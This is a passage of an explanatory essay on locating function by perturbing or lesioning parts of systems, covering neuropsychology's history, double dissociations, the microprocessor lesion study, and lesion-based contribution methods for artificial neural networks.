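# Locating function in neural networks, brains and other systems by perturbing their parts

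## What does it mean to locate a function by perturbing the parts of a system?

To find out which parts of a system carry out a function, researchers can disable some of them and measure how well the system still performs. Neurologists worked this way in the nineteenth century, comparing the abilities a patient had lost with the damage later found at autopsy. Biologists now do the same with genes and single nerve cells, and computer scientists with artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The experiments are largely similar across these systems, so the same terms can describe all of them.

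### The ingredients of a study

An element is whatever part the researcher chooses as the unit of analysis, such as a brain region, a neuron, a connection or a gene. There is no naturally correct choice. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 artificial neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They analysed it once with the neurons as elements and once with the 51 connections between them.

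A perturbation is any change that an experimenter or an accident imposes on an element. A lesion is a perturbation that removes the element's normal contribution, and people who work on artificial networks usually call it an ablation. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on any value, and a neuron by cutting all its connections. A stroke also causes a lesion, but nobody chooses its location or size.

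The researcher also needs a function and a performance score, the number that measures how well the system performs that function. For the game-playing network the score was points. The intact network averaged 337, against 148 for a program that picks its moves at random. Other functions need a more contrived score. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed tests of whether worms with missing neurons could still find their way to a chemical. The score was the number of arrivals at the chemical's peak minus the number at a control spot across the plate. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) the measure can even be a network's whole output, so that a neuron gets a separate contribution to every pixel of a generated image. An element's importance therefore depends on the function and the score, and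 the same neuron may matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another.

A lesion configuration lists which elements are disabled and which are intact in one test. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin write it as a row of digits, 0 for a lesioned neuron and 1 for an intact one, and divide each performance score by that of the undamaged network. The set of intact elements is called the coalition. The term comes from game theory, where a function v(S) gives the worth of each coalition S of players. In a lesion study, v(S) is the performance score when only the elements in S are intact.

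A device with three parts will serve as an illustration throughout. Picture a lamp, C, wired to two batteries, A and B, either of which is strong enough to light it. The performance score is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it stays dark. Three parts allow eight lesion configurations:

| A | B | C | Coalition | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
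| 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A, B | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A, C | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B, C | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B, C | 1 |

Real studies rarely have the full table, because N elements have 2^N configurations. Researchers test a sample and estimate the results for the rest. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 21 of the 32 possible configurations of five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, and for 31 of the 256 configurations of eight pairs of worm neurons. The 51 connections of the game-playing network have more than two quadrillion configurations.

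The last step turns the scores into one number for each element, its contribution. This could be the performance lost when only that element is missing, but that loss can be very misleading if other elements can take over its role. In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues proposed using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what an element adds over all the orders in which the system could be assembled.

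### Why intervene instead of recording?

Recording the activity of a system's parts is much easier than perturbing them, but it can't establish which parts contribute to a function, because a part can be active during the function without contributing to it. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues showed this with a ten-neuron network they built by hand, in which the activity of neuron 10 served as the network's performance. When they correlated the other neurons' activity with that performance, neuron 9 had a high correlation, although they knew from the wiring that it has no significant part in determining the performance. They had designed the network to mislead methods of analysis, so the example shows that this error is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

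Hearing research suggests that it is not rare for a brain area to be active during a task that does not depend on it. According to Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, recordings implicate the auditory cortex in nearly everything an animal does with sound. Yet when experimenters silence or remove it, animals can usually still tell sounds apart by a single feature such as pitch, at least once they have recovered from the operation. Some temporary silencing experiments do produce severe deficits even on simple tasks, but animals are consistently worse at discriminating complex sounds, such as the calls of other animals. The recordings were accurate, but they could not distinguish the tasks that depend on the auditory cortex from those during which it is merely active.

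The difference matters in medicine. Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues point out in *Causal mapping of human brain function* (2022) that a region whose activity correlates with a symptom may be causing the symptom, compensating for it, or doing neither. Suppressing the region could therefore help the patient, harm them or have no effect.

An experimenter who disables an element sets its state from outside. If performance drops, the cause cannot be a hidden third factor that drove both the element and the performance, which is always a possibility with recordings. This advantage is limited because, as Fakhar and Hilgetag stress, a local lesion often changes activity in distant parts of the brain, an effect called diaschisis. The experimenter can therefore be sure that the lesion caused the deficit and still be wrong about which tissue normally performs the function.

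### Necessity, sufficiency and degree

An element is necessary for a function if the function fails whenever that element is missing. A coalition is sufficient if it can perform the function with everything else disabled. In the three-part device, C is necessary, and A and C together are sufficient, as are B and C. Battery A is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself, but it would be odd to say it has nothing to do with the light. This is one reason to measure how much each element contributes. The other is that performance in real systems is seldom all or nothing. Damage may lower a network's score by a tenth, for example, and researchers want to rank the network's elements by how much they matter.

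Neuroscientists often use "sufficient" in another sense. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* treats inhibiting a circuit as a test of whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and activating it as a test of whether it is sufficient to drive that behaviour. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which electrical stimulation of one auditory area in monkeys pushed their judgements of sounds towards the category that the stimulated cells favoured. Because the rest of the monkey's brain was intact and working, the result shows that the area can influence the decision, but not that it could make the decision alone.

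Whether "necessary" or "sufficient" is the right word depends on whether it describes the part or the damage. If destroying region X always abolishes ability Y, then X is necessary for Y, and a lesion of X is sufficient for the loss of Y. Other lesions may also abolish Y. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of amnesia, which doctors associate with the hippocampus but which can also follow damage elsewhere.

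Living tissue adds a further complication because it changes over time. Suppose a patient loses an ability after a stroke and regains it months later, as the surviving circuits adapt. Was the damaged region necessary for that ability? *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises this question but gives no general answer, and there may be none. One can say that the region was necessary to the brain as it was on the day of the stroke, and that the brain later became a different system.

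### Localised or distributed?

All of this assumes that functions have locations, which people disputed for well over a century. Around 1800 the German anatomist Franz Joseph Gall taught that each part of the brain has its own speciality, and placed language in the frontal lobes behind the eyes. He also believed that the shape of the skull revealed these specialities, which hurt his case. His chief opponent, the French physician Pierre Flourens, pioneered the surgical removal of brain tissue in the 1820s. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, Flourens held that the nervous system acts as a whole and that no one can assign mental processes to particular parts of it.

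Opinion turned in 1861. *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language* (Tremblay and Brambati, 2024) describes how the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined a man named Leborgne, who could say nothing but "tan". Leborgne died within days, and the autopsy showed damage to the third frontal convolution, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. A few months later Broca found damage in much the same place in a second patient, Lelong, who could say only a handful of words. Both men had still understood what others said to them. Broca concluded that the integrity of this fold "seems indispensable to the exercise of the faculty of articulate language" (translation in Hektoen International, 2021). This carefully hedged claim of necessity rested on damage whose location and extent Broca could not control. Almost 150 years later, a reanalysis of the two brains found that both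 lesions reached well beyond the third frontal convolution.

Carl Wernicke strengthened the case for localisation in 1874. His patients could talk but did not understand speech, and he traced this to damage in the temporal lobe. Damage in different places went with different losses, which is hard to explain if the cortex works as an undivided mass.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley nevertheless reached a view close to Flourens's by experiment. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes a study in which he destroyed between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex in each of 19 rats that had learned the way out of a maze, then tested whether they remembered the route. He found no part of the cortex that held the memory. In his 1929 book he drew two principles from such work. Equipotentiality is "the apparent capacity of any intact part of a functional brain" to take over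 functions that other parts have lost, as quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. Mass action is the principle that, for some habits, learning after an injury depends on how much cortex the animal has lost, not where.

It is unclear how far this applies beyond rats in mazes. *The Influence of “Background Theories”* (Liggieri, 2026) quotes a 1933 letter in which the primatologist Robert Yerkes told Lashley that he should have limited one of his statements to the rat, and Lashley conceded the point. Later work on hearing seems to support Yerkes's warning. Rats can still locate sounds without an auditory cortex, but cats, ferrets and monkeys without one do very badly at it.

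Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, thinks that historians make too much of the division into two camps, and a measure from Aharonov-Barki and colleagues bears her out. If a function were completely distributed, every element would make the same contribution to it. They therefore scale the contributions of the N elements to sum to 1, take their standard deviation (a measure of how far the contributions spread around their average), and divide it by the largest value it could have:

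L = std(c) / √((N − 1)/N²)

L is 0 when all elements contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. Three small networks evolved to steer simulated foraging animals had values of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so function in them was neither as localized as Gall's view would imply nor as evenly distributed as Flourens's would.

### From the scalpel to the off switch

For a long time, all lesions were permanent. Surgical removal lets the surgeon see what is gone, but it also cuts nerve fibres that only pass through the area, and the brain begins to reorganise before anyone can test it. Researchers can also test only a few configurations in each animal, because removed tissue cannot be put back.

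Reversible methods changed this. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe how experimenters lay a small loop on the surface of the cortex and pump cold fluid through it, which keeps the tissue underneath nearly silent, for hours if necessary. Transcranial magnetic stimulation disturbs a patch of cortex for milliseconds to minutes by sending magnetic pulses through the skull. It works on human volunteers but does not reach deep structures. In optogenetics, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen cells, which the experimenter can then switch on or off with light, with millisecond precision. These methods let experimenters test the same animal with several different lesions and return it to normal in between. But none of them targets a region exactly. Silencing the whole region will probably silence some of its neighbours too, while sparing the neighbours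 may leave enough of the region working to do its job.

Artificial networks avoid most of these problems. The experimenter can set a unit's output to exactly zero, leave every other setting unchanged, run the test and then restore the unit. Nothing heals or relearns unless someone trains the network again. This makes artificial networks useful for testing the methods themselves. *Who Does What?* used ten neurons, and later work has used large image classifiers and language models.

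### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce a number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs from the one before. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) treats every neuron as a player in a game and removes it by setting its activation to zero. Networks that process images often use filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond wherever a certain pattern occurs. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses filters as its elements.

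Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are built differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later components work on the sum of all earlier outputs. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model must supply a pronoun. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block consists of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. Some models replace it with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many such blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

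A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these logits into the probability that each token comes next. Researchers who ablate parts of the model often measure its performance by the correct token's logit, or by that logit minus the logit of a wrong token.

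## What must a lesion study assume, and why can single lesions mislead?

A lesion study measures a damaged system, but researchers usually want to know how the intact system works, and they have to make assumptions to infer one from the other. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study people with brain injuries to work out the structure of the normal mind, have probably spelled out these assumptions most carefully. The usual reference is *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (Caramazza, 1986). *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses what the assumptions do and do not allow.

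### Four assumptions

The lesion must affect only its target, which is easy to ensure in an artificial network but not in a brain.

A lesion study must also assume that the rest of the system works as it did before. Caramazza calls this transparency. The psychologist Max Coltheart calls it subtractivity, because it implies that brain damage can remove components from the mind but can't add new ones. Davies points out that a patient who finds a new way to do an old task need not violate this assumption, since the new way may only use the surviving components differently. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, attacks a stronger version, which she calls locality, that the undamaged components go on functioning just as they did. She thinks it is probably false in general. Taken literally, it is false of most artificial networks, because a neuron downstream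 of the lesion keeps its weights but receives different inputs, so its activation changes.

A lesion study must also assume that the loss of performance equals the contribution of the missing part. Under this assumption, if a network scores 100 points intact and 70 without neuron X, then X contributes 30. That would be right if neurons contributed separately, as the shops in a chain contribute to its total sales. The closest counterpart in neuropsychology is the assumption of modularity, that the mind consists of somewhat independent components.

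Finally, researchers must assume universality, meaning that all healthy people share the same organisation. Otherwise, they could learn nothing about anyone else from a patient's injury. A component can work better in one person than in another, but every healthy person must have it. Because injuries differ, Caramazza argued that researchers should study patients one by one rather than average them, and ask which single model of the normal mind could explain every patient.

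The assumption of universality may not hold. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023) raises the possibility that healthy people also differ in how they perform the same task. A network model of reading shows how this could matter. It reads words aloud by two routes, one through their meanings and one straight from letters to sounds. The psychologist David Plaut changed two settings to vary how many irregular words, such as "pint", the direct route learned to handle. The more it had learned, the less a lesion of the meaning route impaired the reading of irregular words. This could explain why some patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings misread such words while others read them well. Coltheart objects that the explanation is circular. Usually nobody has measured how a patient's two routes divided the work before the injury, so one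 can always assume whatever division fits the result.

### What a single lesion misses

In single-lesion analysis, the score of a part is the performance of the intact system minus its performance without that part. For the lamp with two batteries, this gives:

- Battery A: 1 − 1 = 0
- Battery B: 1 − 1 = 0
- Lamp C: 1 − 0 = 1

Single lesions give each battery a score of 0 and the lamp a score of 1. But if a researcher trusted these scores and removed both "useless" batteries, the lamp would not light. Nothing in the data would reveal the problem. Each lesion affected only its target, the surviving battery worked exactly as before, and the three scores add up to 1, the performance of the intact device. The only assumption that failed is that the loss from removing a part equals the part's contribution. A battery's contribution depends on whether the other one is working. If A is already flat,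 removing B reduces performance from 1 to 0.

The reading model has the same problem. Both of its routes can handle irregular words, so removing the meaning route completely may cause no visible harm. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the part does nothing for the function or that another part can compensate for its loss. Single lesions can't distinguish between these two cases, however many are done.

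### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that one deficit is weak evidence. In the 1950s a surgeon removed parts of the inner (medial) temporal lobe from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when a patient loses one ability and keeps another.

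HM's case fits two separate memory systems, but it also fits a single system on which long-term memory makes heavier demands. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this with a damaged knee, which may stop someone from running but not from walking, even though walking also needs the knee.

A patient known as KF had the opposite problem. After a head injury damaged his left parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain, he could recall only the first of two digits he heard. Yet he could still form long-term memories normally. According to Davies, when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. In the leading model of the time, memories had to pass through the short-term store to reach the long-term one.

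HM and KF form a double dissociation because each could do what the other could not. If long-term memory were just the harder of two tasks for a single system, KF should have failed at it too. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, also required the two patients to have lesions in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that condition because they wanted to identify the mind's components, not locate them. Their version is therefore much weaker evidence about location than Teuber's.

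A difference in severity can also look like a double dissociation. Suppose that as damage increases, performance on task 1 barely drops at first and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and a severely injured one 10 and 40. Each does better on a different task, although both have damage to the same system. Shallice's solution was to require each patient to outscore the other on his or her better task. Here the severely injured patient scores lower on both tasks, so the pair fails the test, whereas HM and KF pass it.

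### Double dissociations in lesioned networks

Even a double dissociation, in which two lesions produce opposite patterns of impairment, does not prove that a system has separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that he and Shallice had trained to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to a rough version of the meaning, and a second set, the clean-up pathway, refined it. Every word used both sets. Removing 20 per cent of the first set badly impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70 per cent of the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

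Real patients show the same contrast. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one who could read 55 per cent of abstract words but 36 per cent of concrete ones, and another who could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. The network showed this contrast without having separate modules for abstract and concrete words, which would be the obvious explanation. Its concrete words had more features of meaning than its abstract words, and so came to depend more on clean-up.

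Bullinaria thinks the dispute over this result is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, and the two kinds of word depend on those jobs to different degrees. On this view, the double dissociation revealed a real division of labour, but a researcher could easily have misnamed it.

This is harder to say of another of Plaut's findings. As Malharin and colleagues describe it, random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. They tested this in a simpler network without hidden units, training ten versions and making ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. When they removed random connections between letters and meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. Their standard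 was lenient, though, because they counted a copy as a reversal even if its error was only slightly larger on concrete words.

Network size may matter too. In a small network, a single unit can contribute so much that it acts as a module in its own right, and losing it can change performance in any direction. In simulations that Bullinaria ran with Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. Avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had ten units each, so some of his reversals may be artefacts of the network's small size.

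Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow measured how rare such reversals are. As Davies recounts, they trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs kept at least 95 per cent of their original performance while irregular verbs fell to half or less. Exactly one copy showed the reverse. Davies puts the chance of a double dissociation in this network at about 1.3 in a million, which is what one gets for two copies picked at random:

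2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013

To weigh a double dissociation as evidence, we also need to know the chance of finding one in a network with separate routes for the two kinds of verb. Davies proposes an experiment to measure this. If that chance were a hundred times higher than in a network without them, a double dissociation would multiply the odds in favour of separate routes by a hundred. But neuropsychologists don't pick patients at random. The patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known, and a field that examines thousands of injured people will come across some very unlikely cases.

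Shallice did much to establish the method but knew it was fallible. In 1988 he pointed out that two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, although nobody thinks each part of the field has its own module. He also complained that colleagues had begun to treat the inference from dissociations to separate subsystems almost as a matter of logic. Davies defends the method more modestly, treating a double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence that supports separate components when they explain it better than the alternatives do.

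This seems right, and some of the best uses of patients don't depend on finding modules. KF's memory was evidence against the leading model, whichever model turned out to be correct. Chater similarly argues that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. But these arguments defend conclusions about the mind's components. *From Action to Cognition* (2021) likewise credits lesion studies mainly with identifying functional sub-components, not specialised areas of the brain.

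### Damage at a distance

A brain injury can also cause a loss of function in intact regions far from the damage, which makes it even harder to locate a function. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the term diaschisis for this effect in 1914. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, for instance, the opposite half of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, often becomes less active even though the stroke didn't damage it. According to Fakhar and Hilgetag, the disturbance can also reach regions with no direct connection to the damaged site.

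In 1966, James Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of the brain in cats, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side of space. He then destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things, on the side of the brain that still had its visual cortex. The cats began to turn again towards objects on the side where they had seemed blind.

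The usual explanation is that the colliculus on the injured side could still guide these movements, but it had lost the support of the cortex and was suppressed by inhibition from the other side of the midbrain. The second lesion removed that inhibition. When a second lesion restores performance lost through a first, the result is called a paradoxical lesion effect. This one is known as the Sprague effect.

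The visual cortex was necessary for turning towards objects only while the opposite colliculus was intact. Anyone who had made only the first lesion would have concluded that it was always necessary. Single lesions understated the contribution of the batteries, but here a single lesion overstated that of the cortex. Fakhar and Hilgetag found pairs of lesions with a similar effect in their game-playing network. They argue that double dissociations do not prevent such errors, because each of the two lesions is still made on its own.

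### The microprocessor study

Nobody can check the conclusions of a lesion study on a brain against the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical version. Another team had already photographed the silicon of several chips and worked out the wiring of the processor's 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor.

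Jonas and Kording used three games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it stuck in the "on" state, and then tried to start each game. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they tested only whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame.

| Result of the lesion | Transistors |
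|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| All games start | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, presumably through a slip.)

Jonas and Kording call the finding about the 186 transistors "grossly misleading", because no transistor specialises in a game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and a program fails if it needs a circuit that no longer works. A different game would probably need a different set of circuits, so the results are unlikely to carry over. But a neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might think that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors and others were Space Invaders transistors. Lesioning one of each would even produce a textbook double dissociation, with both lesions in precisely known places.

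The data show that the system needs certain transistors to start Donkey Kong but not to start Space Invaders. The mistake is to infer from this what the transistors are for. The psychologist Richard Gregory had made the same point about radios decades earlier. If a radio howls after someone removes a resistor, it doesn't follow that the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect are no easier to interpret. Some may have backups, like the batteries, and others may do nothing until the game is under way. The choice of lesion also matters, because forcing a transistor on has no effect if it would have stayed on throughout the start-up anyway, however important it is.

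Defenders of lesion methods can reply that the behaviours were badly chosen, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. Starting a game involves many operations. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it ran. They add that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to design tasks that need only one aspect of the brain. They also warn against generalising freely from a processor to a brain.

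Another reply is that single transistors were the wrong elements to lesion. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), an imaginary neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few with faulty video output, finds that their damage overlaps on the video card, and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display. Lesions work here because the card is a unit with one job and the test isolates that job. Jonas and Kording accept that lesioning something as large as the graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they, like Brown, treat locating a function as only the start of understanding it. In practice, nobody knows which units of the brain would correspond to the video card, as Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out.

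Fakhar and Hilgetag instead blame the practice of lesioning one element at a time, and call for testing all possible combinations. Combined lesions could expose backups among the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing, and give a fairer account of how much each transistor contributes to starting a game. But they would not by themselves reveal that a group of transistors adds numbers, because the performance score would still measure only whether the game starts. Testing every combination is also impractical, since the pairs alone would require about 6.2 million double lesions.

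## Can contributions be found by learning to predict the effects of many lesions?

Researchers may not need to test every combination of lesions. They could test a sample, learn a rule that predicts performance under the other combinations, and derive each part's contribution from that rule. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues developed a method based on this idea, the Performance Prediction Algorithm.

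### A weighted sum and a curve

The algorithm assumes that performance under every lesion configuration follows one formula:

predicted performance = f(m · c)

Here m is the lesion configuration, a row of 0s and 1s, and c is a list of contributions, one per element. The product m · c is the sum of the contributions of the intact elements, and f is a smooth curve that converts this sum into a performance score. The curve can have almost any shape, but it must never fall as the sum rises, because the method assumes that losing more of what matters never improves performance. Contributions can be negative, and their absolute values add up to 1.

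The curve lets the method handle redundancy. If the two batteries, A and B, each contribute 0.25 and the lamp, C, contributes 0.5, the sum is at least 0.75 whenever the lamp lights and at most 0.5 whenever it stays dark. A curve that rises from 0 to 1 between those two values predicts all eight results perfectly, and each battery scores 0.25 instead of the 0 it got from single lesions.

Unfortunately, other contributions work just as well:

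| Intact parts | Sum if A, B, C contribute 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | Sum if they contribute 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B alone | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C and one battery | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second version the curve has to rise between 0.8 and 0.9, and the predictions are again perfect. Any positive contributions work as long as the lamp's is the largest, even if the two identical batteries get different ones. So a rule can predict the effect of every lesion correctly without showing how much each part contributes. Kaufman and colleagues later preferred the Shapley value to methods that minimise prediction error, partly because the Shapley value gives only one answer. The lamp is an extreme case, though. In a larger system with graded performance, the same contributions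 have to fit many more scores, so fewer sets of contributions usually work.

### How the algorithm fits the data

The best contributions and curve are those that minimise the average squared error over all 2^N configurations, where P(m) is the measured performance:

E = (1/2^N) Σ [f(m · c) − P(m)]²

In practice the researcher has only a sample of configurations and minimises the error on those. The right curve depends on the contributions and vice versa, so the algorithm starts with random contributions and improves the curve and the contributions in turn.

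With the contributions fixed, it calculates m · c for each tested configuration, sorts the configurations by that sum, and uses isotonic regression to find the never-falling sequence closest to the measured scores. If the scores in order are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the middle two are the wrong way round, so it replaces both with their average, 0.5. A smoothing spline, a flexible curve made of short joined pieces, then turns the resulting staircase into a smooth f.

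With the curve fixed, the algorithm improves the contributions by training a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. Its inputs are the 0s and 1s of the lesion configuration, its weights are the contributions, and its output passes through f. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the measured performance. The algorithm then rescales the contributions and refits the curve, repeating the cycle until the error stops falling or it reaches a set number of rounds.

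### Tests on networks with known workings

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried this on their hand-built network of ten neurons. Besides the misleading activity of neuron 9, the network has several other features that could mislead an analysis. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 are redundant. Neurons 2 and 3 must be on together to switch neuron 8 into a state in which it can respond. Neuron 10, the output, also feeds back into the rest of the network. To lesion a neuron, they disconnected it from the others but let it stay active. Otherwise, a lesion of neuron 10 would have abolished performance by definition, and they could not have measured the effect of its feedback.

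They trained the algorithm on 64 of the 1,024 possible configurations, some with light damage and some with very heavy damage. Ten rounds of fitting were enough. On a test set of 230 configurations with all degrees of damage, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978.

The algorithm avoided the mistake about neuron 9 that comes from correlating activity with performance. It also detected the importance of neurons 4 to 6, which single lesions missed, and the subtle effect of the feedback from neuron 10. These results agree with the wiring, but the wiring shows only which neurons matter, so it can't confirm that a particular neuron's contribution is 0.15 rather than 0.1.

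A second test used networks from *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (1999), in which Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin evolved them to steer simulated animals in search of food. Earlier analysis had shown that these networks contain a command neuron, which switches the network between very different modes of behaviour. Some also used feedback from their motor neurons, which control movement, as part of their memory. An animal that could sense its position did not need this feedback.

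| Controller | Correlation of predicted and actual performance | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| With position sensor, no need for motor feedback | 0.9999 | 0.56 |
| Relies on motor feedback | 0.9922 | 0.35 |
| Relies on motor feedback | 0.9967 | 0.47 |

The command neuron received a high contribution score in all three networks. The motor neurons' scores were near zero in the first network and much higher in the other two, which is consistent with the earlier analysis.

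In 2003, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues developed the algorithm into functional contribution analysis, described in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. They found that the contributions of neurons in evolved networks were stable, which suggests that the freedom in the lamp example is less of a problem in these networks. The method's predictions for multiple lesions were also significantly better than those based on single lesions. They then applied the analysis to individual connections to identify the ones that form a network's backbone.

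### Localisation and specialisation

The last column of the table shows the localisation index L, which runs from 0 (equal contributions) to 1 (a single contributor). L is highest for the network whose motor neurons contribute almost nothing, because the contributions are then concentrated in fewer neurons.

A network that performs several tasks has a separate list of contributions for each. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues arrange these lists in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each task. Localisation measures how uneven a column is. They also define an index of specialisation, which measures how uneven a row is. The index is low for a neuron that contributes equally to every task and high for one that contributes to a single task. A task can therefore be highly localised in an unspecialised neuron, if that neuron dominates every other task too.

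Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used the localisation index to compare networks in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*. They made the foraging task harder by requiring the simulated animal to stand still on its food for an exact number of steps before eating. They evolved networks for waits of one to six steps and calculated 1 minus the localisation index, using Shapley values as the contributions. The longer the wait, the more evenly contributions were spread across the neurons of successful networks. Networks whose neurons could accumulate input over time were more localised than networks of simpler neurons and evolved more successfully. This seems a sensible use of the index, although only a few networks succeeded at the longest waits.

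The indices are only as reliable as the contributions they summarise. For the lamp, the two perfect solutions in the earlier table give localisation values of 0.25 and 0.70.

### When losing a second part helps

Because f can never fall, the algorithm can't represent some systems. Suppose parts A and B inhibit each other, and either one blocks the function unless the other inhibits it. Performance is 1 when both are intact or both are lesioned, but 0 when only one is lesioned. This is an idealised paradoxical lesion effect, like the recovery of Sprague's cats after their second operation.

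Let a and b be the contributions of the two parts. The curve would have to satisfy four conditions:

- both lesioned: f(0) = 1
- only A intact: f(a) = 0
- only B intact: f(b) = 0
- both intact: f(a + b) = 1

Since f never falls and f(a) is lower than f(0), a must be negative, and b must be negative for the same reason. Then a + b is smaller than a, so f(a + b) can't be higher than f(a), which is 0. But the last condition requires f(a + b) to be 1, so no such curve can fit the data with any pair of contributions.

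More data would not help, because there are only these four configurations. The algorithm's lowest possible average squared error is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for a rule that always predicts 0.5. It can reach 1/6 with two positive contributions, two negative ones or one of each, so we can't tell from the fit whether a part helps or hinders.

One remedy is to add a term for the two parts together. If a and b now stand for the state of each part, 1 for intact and 0 for lesioned, then 1 − a − b + 2ab gives the right answer in all four cases. Kaufman and colleagues use a function of this kind with a term for every subset of elements, which can reproduce any set of results. For N elements it has 2^N terms, or 32 for their five yeast genes, which is too many for a biologist to make sense of. They now use a predictor only to fill in the configurations that nobody has tested, then calculate Shapley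 values from the completed set instead of reading contributions directly off the predictor.

### Regression on random ablations

Researchers now apply much the same idea to networks with tens of thousands of components. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call the general problem component modelling: predicting what a network would output for a given input if some of its components were missing. Their method drops the curve and uses a plain weighted sum plus a constant:

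predicted output = m · w + b

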